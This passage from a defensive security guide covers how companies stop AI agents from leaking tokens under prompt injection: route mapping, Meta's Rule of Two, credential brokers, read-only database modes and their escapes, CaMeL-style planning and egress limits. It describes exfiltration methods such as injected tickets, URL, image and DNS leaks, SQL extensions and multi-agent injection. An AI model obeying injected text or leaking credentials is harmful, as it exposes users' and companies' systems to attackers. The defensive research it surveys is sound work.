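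The argument is strong for a programmer's everyday work but weaker for an agent that holds valuable tokens and reads strangers' text, because a single miss can give the attacker access to other systems. OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer provides training to recognise dishonest customers but expects some to succeed, so its software also limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI does the same in ChatGPT with a separate check on links that would send information from the conversation to an outsider.

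## Mapping the routes and removing tokens the agent does not need

To limit the damage from an injection that gets past every filter, a company has to know what the agent can reach. If the agent has access to tokens, the company needs to list every place where the agent can read a token, every input that an outsider can write to, and every way the agent can send data out. A leak requires one item from each list. OpenAI does something similar for ChatGPT, looking for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

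### Making the three lists

The list of token stores should include everything the agent's accounts can open, even if the agent doesn't need it for its job. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the *.env* file, but its terminal could open it, so that file belongs on the list. *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's description of the security of its own agent workflows, warns that an agent with a terminal can find credentials in configuration files, workflow logs, SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other computers) and the records Linux keeps of running programs. An audit in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, found credentials in shell startup files, *.env* files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

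The agent's own configuration files are easy to overlook as a place where tokens are stored. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, including 2,117 confirmed as working, and notes that popular setup guides often recommend putting API keys there. The same token may also be stored in several places. On 6,943 machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud supply-chain attack, GitGuardian counted 33,185 different credentials in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each. Someone who removes a token from one file should search for other copies before crossing it off the list.

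Outside inputs include tickets, incoming email, web pages and anything software copies from them, such as the customer emails that ended up in Jira. Titles, file names and form fields count too. If the agent saves notes for later sessions, the notes can carry an outsider's instructions into a session with no other outside input. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check that such stored material can't silently redirect sensitive actions.

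A reviewer can find the ways a token could leak by listing everything the agent can write or request and checking who could read it. Ticket replies, public logs and images that load in the chat window are easier to miss than email and web requests.

### A support agent with 24 routes

A support agent at an online shop might have access to two token stores, a database table and a shared mailbox where staff have sent each other API keys. Outsiders can write to three of its inputs: support tickets, emails and the web pages that customers link to. Data can leave through four exits, which are web requests, emails, ticket replies and the images that its chat window loads from outside addresses. A leak can combine any token store, input and exit, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible routes.

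| Change | Calculation | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 × 4 | 24 |
| Remove one exit | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| Remove one outside input | 2 × 2 × 4 | 16 |
| Remove one token store | 1 × 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Remove all exits | 2 × 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Add a content filter | 2 × 3 × 4 | 24, each less likely to work |

An attacker needs only one route, so the number of routes doesn't measure the risk. Turning off images in the chat window leaves 18 routes, and every token can still leak by email, so the change barely hinders a determined attacker. Removing the API keys from the mailbox helps more because those keys can no longer leak from there by any exit, though the tokens in the database are as exposed as before.

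The number of routes falls to zero only if one of the lists is empty. A support agent has to read customers' messages, so the shop can't empty the list of inputs. It could remove all the exits by having the agent draft replies for a person to send, though that person would then have to notice any token in a draft. The shop may also find that the agent never needed the tokens, in which case it can remove them.

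A filter makes all 24 routes, and any the reviewer missed, less likely to work, but it closes none of them. Each exit comes from a tool, permission or display feature that somebody gave the agent, so a company can in principle list and remove them all. Nobody can list every wording of an attack, so a filter has to classify texts its makers have never seen.

A list of the ways a tool might send data out can easily be incomplete. Willison calls these ways "almost limitless", and some look harmless. Willison (2026) describes how injected text could make an agent in the note-taking product Notion send out a client list through a web search tool, which seemed only to bring information in. The tool also accepted web addresses, so the agent could put the list in an address on the attacker's server. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through emails to the user's own inbox, which it could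 send without approval. These emails seem safe because outsiders can't read the inbox, but they could contain images, and opening such an email sent data to an outside website.

A company can make such omissions less dangerous by blocking every exit that isn't on an allowlist. If the reviewer forgets a legitimate exit, some task fails and somebody complains, whereas a dangerous exit left off a blocklist stays open and nobody notices. The lists also go out of date, because an update may let a read-only connector write. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping new actions off until their owner has reviewed them.

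### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns similar reasoning into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by altering records, or communicate externally.

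An agent should not work without supervision if it needs all three properties in one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. The agent in the Supabase demonstration had all three, since it read customers' tickets, could open the token table and could write messages that customers saw.

Meta's example is an email assistant, which could satisfy the rule in several ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes B. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, which removes C.

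An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. It might research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. This switch has to be one-way because any injected instruction from the web stays in the session. If the agent could communicate again, it could send out whatever it had read in the internal systems.

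The lethal trifecta covers only the theft of data, whereas Meta's rule also covers an agent that deletes or changes things. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the wider coverage but objected that Meta's diagram marked combining A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems are sensitive.

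The exception for supervised agents is the rule's weakest part. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. Trusting certain senders can also fail, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email. Since designers count properties within one session, they have to treat notes saved from an earlier session as untrusted input if the agent read outsiders' text in that session. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to giving each agent as little access as possible.

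### Test data in place of production data

A developer who wants an agent's help with a program rarely needs real customers' records. Supabase advises having the agent work on a test database instead. If that database is copied from production, the copied tokens still work, so whoever prepares the copy has to replace each token with a fake one, including tokens that staff or customers have pasted into support messages. The agent's login must also have no access to the production database.

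Browsing agents can similarly work without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, which the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends for any task that doesn't require an account. In such a mode, Comet's assistant couldn't have read the one-time code, because Gmail would have required a login.

### Adding the token after the model has written the request

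Some agents do need to use a token, for instance to look up a parcel with a delivery company. But an agent can use a token without ever reading it. The company keeps the token in a vault, a protected store for credentials, and a separate program called a broker adds it to the agent's requests:

1. The model writes a request that names a service and contains no token.
2. The broker checks that the agent may use this service and that the request is going to the service's own address.
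3. The broker takes the token from the vault, adds it to the request and sends it.
4. The service replies to the broker, which removes the token if it appears in the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

The broker adds the token only after the model has finished writing, so no injected text can persuade the model to reveal it.

GitHub's agent workflows, the healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* and the system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* all work roughly like this. Anthropic's system replaced a design that kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. Anthropic considered only limiting what each token could do, but decided this was not enough because it would have to assume that Claude couldn't do much with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

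Anthropic handles Git differently, building each repository's token into the connection when it sets up the sandbox. A company that does the same should check where the token is stored, because Git can save it in a plain-text configuration file that the agent may be able to read.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, tested a broker with scripted attacks that asked for an API key. The attacks always got the key in two systems that gave it to the agent directly, and never with the broker. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the agent had no key to reveal. The more informative result is that the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, so speed is no reason to avoid one.

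#### The September 2026 evaluation

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a commercial product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. ("Tokens" in the title means units of text.) All five researchers work for Corvic. On 27 September 2026 they ran code in the sandbox where an agent's code would run and made 16 checks in seven areas. All 16 gave the results they had decided beforehand to expect.

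The code made a successful request to GitHub without having a token. It found no credentials in its 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs often keep them. Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no token, and an unrelated service rejected the code's request because it carried no credential. The vault was therefore adding the token to the GitHub request but not to everything the code sent. The code also couldn't reach the internal addresses where cloud machines get their own credentials.

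One connection failed because the vault put the key for an economic data service in the request's header, but the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the security checks.

Sixteen hand-picked checks can't give a failure rate, as Kenney and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test redirects, which might carry a token to another address, or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over. They also didn't run an agent on injected text, which they call the most valuable next step. In place of a measurement, they scored each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact and multiplied the two:

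| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Token goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connection has too much access | 20 | 15 |

Staff at Corvic, the vendor, based these scores on their own judgement, so the exact numbers mean little. But Corvic has an incentive to make its product look useful, and even its staff think it barely reduces the risk from a connection with too much access.

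### Misusing a token the agent never sees

*Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. A broker protects the tokens it holds from theft. It doesn't by itself stop an attacker from misusing the agent's access, because it adds the token to the agent's requests whether or not an attacker prompted them.

A broker alone would not have prevented the Supabase leak. It could have kept the service_role key away from the agent, but the agent leaked tokens from the integration_tokens table, not that key. The agent would still have requested the table's rows, the broker would have added the key to the request, and the database would have returned the tokens as ordinary data. To protect the tokens, the company has to move them into the vault too, or give the agent a database role that can't read the table.

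Jin and colleagues also tried to make the agent use its key for requests outside its permitted scope. Every attempt failed with or without the broker, so the test can't show whether the broker helps.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, each controls which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the company has approved the details of a call, such as the account receiving a payment. In a related test of 27 models, when injected text presented an unapproved call as part of the task, the 12 cheaper models attempted it 60 percent of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19 percent of the time.

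Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules that the company wrote in advance and the model can't change. An attacker's text may change the account number in a call, but it can't add that account to the approved list. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned the reason for each refusal. Even simple rules need testing with odd inputs. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", which computers never treat as greater than a limit.

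### Scope, lifetime and spending limits

A company can also reduce the harm from a leaked token by limiting its scope, which is the set of things its holder may do. If the shop's agent only checks delivery dates, its token should let it read orders and nothing more. A token also should not let its holder create new tokens, because a thief could then use it to make a replacement before it expires.

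*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends short-lived tokens that each work for only one task. An attacker who finds such a token in a ticket the next morning can't use it, because it has expired. But a program watching the ticket could use it within seconds, so a short lifetime doesn't make up for a broad scope.

Willison advises that credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. A spending limit caps the bill if a thief uses a stolen cloud key to rent computers, but it doesn't stop the thief from copying data. An agent that makes payments needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment, because an attacker can request many small payments. GitHub lets customers set a similar limit on changes, such as three pull requests per run.

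### After a token has leaked

When an agent leaks a token, the company has to stop the agent and cancel the token. OpenAI points out that these are separate steps. Ending the agent's task may leave its tokens valid, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. A broker can refuse to issue new tokens, but the ones it has already issued keep working until they expire or somebody cancels them.

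Vendors disagree about how quickly to cancel a leaked secret. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* tells companies to replace it and cancel the old one immediately. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* advises finding out what will break before revoking anything. Waiting makes sense if a token has turned up in an internal file with no sign that an outsider has seen it. After a leak through an agent, the company should assume that the attacker has the token and cancel it immediately, because a broken integration will usually do less harm than a stolen token that still works.

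GitHub's *Organize leak remediation* starts with confirming the leak and checking whether the secret still works, then moves on to revoking or rotating it, updating the systems that used it and testing them. Adapted for an agent that has obeyed injected text, a sensible order is:

1. Stop the agent and save its records.
2. Cancel the leaked token and any sessions or further tokens that a thief could have obtained with it.
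3. Give a new token to the systems that need one, and check that they work.
4. Search the service's logs for use of the old token, and cancel any other credentials the thief could have read.
5. Remove the injected text and every copy of the token from tickets, logs and chat histories. In a code repository, deleting the line isn't enough, because HashiCorp warns that the secret remains in Git's history.
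6. Close the route, repeat the attack with a fake token, and restart the agent only if the attack fails.

Stopping the agent comes first because the injected text may still be in the ticket. If the company puts the new token in the same table while the agent is running, the next request for recent tickets could leak it too.

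## Separating read access from write access

An agent may still be able to read some tokens after a company has removed every one it can. The company can then set permissions so that the process that reads secrets or strangers' text can't write anywhere strangers can read. The Supabase demonstration lacked this separation because one database login did all the reading and writing.

### One ticket under four set-ups

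The table shows what would happen with the ticket from that demonstration in four set-ups. It assumes the worst case, in which any model that reads the injected instructions obeys them.

| Set-up | Can the agent read the token? | Can the token reach the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Full service_role access | Yes | Yes, as a message on the ticket |
| Read-only mode | Yes | Not as a message, but possibly through another tool |
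| Role that can write messages but can't open the token table | Not from that table | Only if a copy lies somewhere the role can read |
| Two model contexts with checked fields between them | Yes, but the ticket can't tell it to | Not on the ticket's instructions |

In read-only mode, the agent still reads the ticket and queries the token table, but PostgreSQL rejects the new message. Supabase warns that injected text can still expose private data in this mode, so a company should assume the read-only login can read the token table. After the query, the tokens are in the agent's context and probably on the developer's screen. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, sees "enormous risk" even in a read-only connection.

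An administrator can instead give the agent a narrow role that can read and add to the two support tables but has no rights to integration_tokens. The query for tokens then fails, so the agent has nothing from that table to post. But it can still read every customer's messages and write on every ticket. An attacker could have it copy another customer's conversation, including any API key that customer pasted in, onto the attacker's own ticket.

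A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News proposed a rule in July 2025 that would also prevent this. While an agent processes a user's text, it should keep only the permissions it shares with that user. An agent reading one customer's ticket could then open only what that customer can see. The rule works well for one ticket at a time, but if a developer asks about the latest 20 tickets, the agent can open only what every one of the 20 customers can see, which is almost nothing.

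Another commenter in the same discussion suggested using two model contexts with ordinary code between them. For the support desk, this could work as follows:

1. A reading model receives the text of one ticket and has no tools. It fills in a short form with a category from a list of five and a yes or no for whether the customer is waiting for a refund.
2. Ordinary code attaches the ticket's number from the database, checks that each answer is one of the permitted values and discards anything else.
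3. A query model receives the developer's question and the checked forms, but never the ticket text. It writes and runs the database queries.
4. The code shows the result to the developer. If the developer wants to read a ticket, the code displays it without passing it to the query model.

The injected text can make the reading model choose the wrong category, which may send a ticket to the wrong queue. It can't do much more, because a choice among five categories carries less than three bits of information, too little to describe a table or a destination. If someone adds a free-text summary to the form and the query model reads it, the summary can carry the attacker's instructions to that model, which defeats the separation.

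Separating read access from write access makes the agent somewhat less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a database agent whose model never sees the results of its queries. The model can still write a query and a program to analyse the results, but it can't judge whether the results answer the user's question. The Hacker News commenter notes that Cursor has only one context, so a developer can't get this separation there by changing a setting.

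### Supabase's three settings

Users of Supabase's MCP server choose its limits by adding settings to the web address through which their agent connects:

| Setting | What it disables | If the user leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| read_only | Database writes and 11 tools that make changes | The agent can write |
| project_ref | Other projects and the account tools | The agent can reach every project in the organisation |
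| features | Every group of tools the user doesn't list | Every group except storage is on |

In read-only mode, the server runs SQL as a PostgreSQL user that can't write. This mode also disables 11 tools, including those that change the database's structure, create or pause projects, and deploy edge functions, which are small programs that run on Supabase's servers. Setting project_ref removes the account tools, which can list or create projects. The features setting lets users choose among account, documentation, database, debugging, development, functions, branching and storage tools.

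Supabase recommends read-only mode and a single project by default, and its dashboard fills in these settings. But the basic example in the server's instructions is an address with no settings, so a developer who copies it gives the agent write access to every project. A reviewer should check the settings in the address the agent uses.

Of the three settings, only read_only would have blocked the message to the customer. The tickets and tokens were in the same database, so project_ref would have made no difference. Choosing only the database and documentation groups still leaves the agent with execute_sql, the one tool the attack needs.

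Read-only mode also leaves on the tools that fetch logs and edge function source code, both of which can contain tokens. If the agent doesn't need these tools, the company can turn off the debugging and functions tool groups.

The read-only setting is part of an address in a configuration file, so an agent that can edit the file may be able to remove the setting. A company that builds its own agent can instead use a separate Supabase web interface, still in beta, that always runs queries as Supabase's read-only user. An access token needs only the database_read permission to use this interface. If the token has no other permissions, Supabase enforces the limit on its own side, where the agent can't edit it.

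Supabase's *Model context protocol (MCP)* tells companies not to offer the server to their customers, because it works with the developer's permissions.

### Ways round read-only access

The simplest way around a read-only database setting is to use a different tool, which the setting doesn't affect. An agent that has the token can put it in a web request or a Jira comment, as Cursor did in Simakov's attack.

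A database query can also send data out by itself. An optional PostgreSQL extension called http adds functions that make web requests. According to documentation from Pigsty, a distribution of PostgreSQL, the request takes place inside the SQL statement. A single SELECT, the ordinary command for reading, can therefore fetch a token and send it to a web address. A read-only transaction rejects changes to the database's tables, but this request doesn't change them. A filter on the model's text would miss the token, as it would when SQL copies a token between tables.

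Supabase's *pg_net* describes a similar extension that sends its requests in the background. According to an older version of the page, a request starts only after the database commits the transaction, and the function runs with the rights of its owner instead of those of the role that calls it. Removing write permission from the agent's role may therefore not stop these requests. A read-only transaction should stop them, because pg_net has to store each request in a table before sending it.

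An agent can use either extension only after someone enables it. Supabase's server has a tool that lists a database's extensions, so a company can quickly check whether either is enabled. If the company needs one of them for other work, it should revoke the agent's permission to call the extension's functions. It can then log in with the agent's credentials and try to read the token table, add a message and send a request to a test server. If the agent only needs to read tickets, all three attempts should fail.

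#### Queries that escaped the read-only mode

Sometimes the read-only mode fails. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes such a flaw in the example PostgreSQL server that Anthropic published for developers. The server opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query inside it and then rolled it back. PostgreSQL enforces the read-only limit reliably, but only until the transaction ends.

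The server also accepted several commands in one query. An attacker could have the agent send a query with one command to end the transaction and a second to change the database. The server could not then undo the change by cancelling the transaction, because the transaction had already ended. In the Supabase scenario, an attacker could use the second command to post the tokens on the ticket.

Anthropic released the server with this flaw on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog's engineer found the flaw independently and sent Anthropic a fix on 1 April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code and retired the server on 29 May, but never published a corrected package. In August 2025 the flawed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Zed Industries fixed its own version within a day of hearing from Datadog. That version allows only one command per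 query and discards the database connection afterwards.

The second part of that fix deals with settings on shared connections, which an agent in a restricted role could still change without write permission. Changing the time limit for queries, for example, could make other users' queries fail. This is more a nuisance than a way to steal tokens.

Similar flaws have turned up since. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that Amazon's PostgreSQL server checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so a crafted query could change data in read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a query that could run operating-system commands on the computer hosting the database, if that computer was self-managed. Amazon fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7. The news site Forkast reports that the restricted mode of another product, Postgres MCP Pro, did not block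 functions that read files on the database's computer. Those files may hold tokens.

In all these products, software between the agent and the database tried to recognise or contain dangerous queries. AWS calls a minimal database role "the strongest control", because the database enforces it on every query. For an agent that only reads, AWS suggests granting read access to the schemas, or named groups of tables, that it needs. If the token table is in the same schema as the tickets, granting access to the whole schema would expose the tokens. The company running the agent should instead grant access table by table, and check for functions that run with their owner's rights and could give the agent access to the token table.

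### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The two-context support desk depends on a form that somebody designed for one kind of task. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, presents a more general system called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and has access to tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can use in its plan without seeing their contents.

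*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in the original pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans for the quarantined model to find the address and for the mail tool to send the document there. Injected text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

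CaMeL closes this gap by attaching labels to data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds, which record where a value came from and who may read it. Suppose a developer asks the agent to answer the latest ticket with the status of the customer's integration, which is stored in the same table as the token:

1. The privileged model receives the developer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of Python, that fetches the ticket, finds the integration, drafts a reply and posts it.
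2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and labels the text as coming from an outsider and readable by the customer and staff.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns the name of the integration. The interpreter labels this name as untrusted too, because it comes from the ticket.
4. The interpreter fetches the integration's row from the token table and labels it as readable by staff only.
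5. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the ticket and the row.
6. Before posting the reply, the interpreter checks its labels against the company's policy for that tool. The customer isn't allowed to read the row, so the interpreter refuses to post the reply or asks the developer.

The reply's label in step 6 follows from a simple rule. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) define the readers of a combined value as the people who may read all of its parts:

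{customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

*Flowsh* (2026) states the matching rule for sending: data may leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The rule applies even if the attacker gets the quarantined model to encode the token, because the reply's label depends on the data that went into it, not on what it looks like.

For the same reason, the interpreter would block a harmless reply that says only that the integration is active. To allow such replies, the company has to label the status column as readable by customers and have the program fetch only that column.

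In the original demonstration, the developer asked only for the latest tickets, so the program would not query the token table, and no text in a ticket could add that query. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack, in which injected text told a database agent to open a private database. The attack failed in all five attempts against CaMeL. Five attempts would be weak evidence that a filter works, but CaMeL's design already implies this result.

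#### What can still get out

An attacker can still influence the contents of a permitted message. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The empty summary could mislead the recipient, but it doesn't leak a token.

Labels can also miss information that escapes through the program's behaviour. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that reads a secret number and makes that many web requests. Each request looks harmless, but anyone who counts them learns the number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that a refusal can also reveal private data if an attacker can see the contents of the blocked request, but reveals nothing if it shows only which tool CaMeL blocked. A company should therefore keep detailed error messages out of the ticket.

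These leaks are a smaller worry for tokens than for yes-or-no facts such as a diagnosis. The attacker can't write the program, so a token would leak this way only if a legitimate task required the program to branch or repeat based on the token's characters, and few tasks do.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL stops attacks well, but it prevents an agent from finishing some legitimate tasks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Alizadeh and colleagues also used. Others have measured larger losses. *ATrust* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the share of tasks completed during attacks fell by 33.79 percentage points. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Both papers present a competing defence, so their researchers had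 more reason to tune their own system than CaMeL.

Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before knowing what it will look like. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output to get reasonable results. Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs.

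CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had turned off the policies that inspect labels, so these figures measure only the effect of planning ahead. A company must turn the policies on to protect tokens in permitted messages, and some further tasks will then fail.

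CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical AgentDojo task, GPT-4o with CaMeL processed 2.82 times as much input text and generated 2.73 times as much output as without a defence. Plans are longest for agents that operate a computer's screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model generated about three times as much text as all the calls to the quarantined model combined, because its plan had to cover every screen that might appear.

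CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain a policy for each tool. Willison, who calls it the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, worries about asking ordinary users to do this. Supabase recommends CaMeL to companies that run the whole system, including the model. It suits a support agent that does the same few tasks every day, because an engineer can write the labels and policies once. A developer who asks a coding agent for something different every hour would reach its limits much more often.

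### Systems that build on CaMeL's approach

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to try to recover some of the lost tasks. It lets the planning model read trusted data directly and hides only the data that would make the model's context untrusted. When the plan depends on hidden text, the quarantined model can answer yes or no or choose from a fixed list, as in the support desk's form.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a plain agent followed 152 injected instructions and completed 84 percent of ordinary tasks, averaged over four simulated settings. With label policies added, it followed none that broke the policies, but completed only 42 percent of the tasks. FIDES was equally secure and completed 50 percent, because hiding the untrusted text let it finish some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked.

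*Kairos* and *ATrust* give up some security so that the agent can complete more tasks. In one test, *Kairos* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. That is a good result for an assistant that handles low-value data, but the defence may be too weak to protect tokens from an attacker who keeps trying.

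#### When one agent instructs another

Giving database access to one agent and messaging to another, and running CaMeL on each, does not guarantee the same protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues bypassed this setup by asking a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack and planting an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address as well.

The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, which contained the injected text, in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model read the injected text and planned the extra email.

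The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They made 949 attack attempts per model in each set-up, again with the label policies off:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
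| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defenses, so this test can't show how much CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it. The few attacks that got past CaMeL on the older models all passed from one agent to another, as the job-applicant attack did. A company that builds its own two-context system should check for the same mistake, because one line of code that pastes a ticket into the next model's instructions can cause it.

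#### Rejecting a plan before it runs

CaMeL normally checks a call when the program reaches it, after earlier steps have read data or made changes. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of all the orders in which its steps could run, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the path and can write a new plan.

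A company could use this check to forbid any program that reads the token table and later writes to a customer's ticket. The check assumes a loop might run any number of times, so it will reject some safe programs. Someone also has to think of the rules about the order of steps in advance.

#### Keeping the value out of the model's context

The systems above keep untrusted text away from the planning model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps secrets away from it as well. When a tool returns protected data, a gateway stores the value and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary. When the agent tries to send the value somewhere, a separate program checks the exact request, including the recipient, and only then replaces the reference with the value. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the request fails.

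Unlike a broker alone, this approach covers tokens that a table returns as ordinary data. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.48 to 0.64 percent, but the task completion rate also fell, from 70.10 to 60.82 percent.

The protection depends on the gateway identifying which fields are sensitive. Its summaries can include up to 512 characters from a text field, which is more than enough for most API keys. Marking the integration_tokens table as protected is easy, but a key that a customer pasted into a complaint may still reach the agent.

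## Restricting where the agent's web requests can go

Even when an agent has a token, an egress restriction (a rule enforced outside the model) can limit where the agent sends it. Web requests are a good place to begin because people tend to overlook that opening a page can also send information out.

### How opening a page sends data out

A web address identifies a server and the page to request from it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an agent requests an address on the attacker's site that contains a token, the token therefore ends up in the attacker's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

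Developers sometimes let an agent make GET requests, which fetch pages, and block POST requests, which submit forms and files. The tool can still send data out, even though it seems read-only, because a GET request delivers its address to the server, along with any token in it.

Images can leak a token in the same way. Many chat programs load images from addresses in the model's reply. If one of those addresses contains a token, the user's browser sends the token out as soon as the reply appears, without a click. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram also open links automatically to show a preview, which can leak a token contained in the link. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can use through such apps, is exposed to this leak by default on Telegram. PromptArmor also found that the log viewer on OpenAI's developer platform loaded images from a model's replies even when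 developers had blocked images in their own applications.

These requests come from the user's browser or the messaging service, so a firewall around the agent's computer can't block them. The software that displays the agent's output has to restrict them instead. Web applications can do this with a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other material.

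Name lookups can also leak tokens. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name under it. If an agent tries to reach a name that contains a token and falls under an attacker's domain, the lookup can deliver the token to the attacker's server, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Blocking web traffic therefore doesn't prevent this leak if the agent's computer can still look up any name.

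### Five levels of restriction

The table lists five controls, roughly from strict to loose.

| Control | What the agent can open | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing online | Current information, new software packages and all online services |
| Cached pages only | Copies the provider has already stored | Recent changes, and pages the provider never stored |
| Allowlist | Any page on an approved site | Every other site, until somebody approves it |
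| No addresses written by the model | Addresses from users, searches or other tools | Pages whose address the agent would have to work out |
| Independent index | Addresses a web crawler has already found | Automatic access to new, private or personalised pages |

Cutting off network access works well for an agent that analyses a file or edits a program whose packages are already installed. The agent's commands run in a sandbox with no network connection, and a separate program outside the sandbox exchanges text with the model. The sandbox must also block DNS lookups. It restricts only what runs inside it, so an agent with a database tool that runs outside the sandbox could still post a token on a customer's ticket.

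#### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to cached pages, so the agent does not contact the live site and the attacker has no new log entry to read. Willison notes that OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026 and later began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones.

The mode disables or limits several features:

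- Search results may be out of date, limited or missing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies, and it can't fetch images from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- Users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, use the network.
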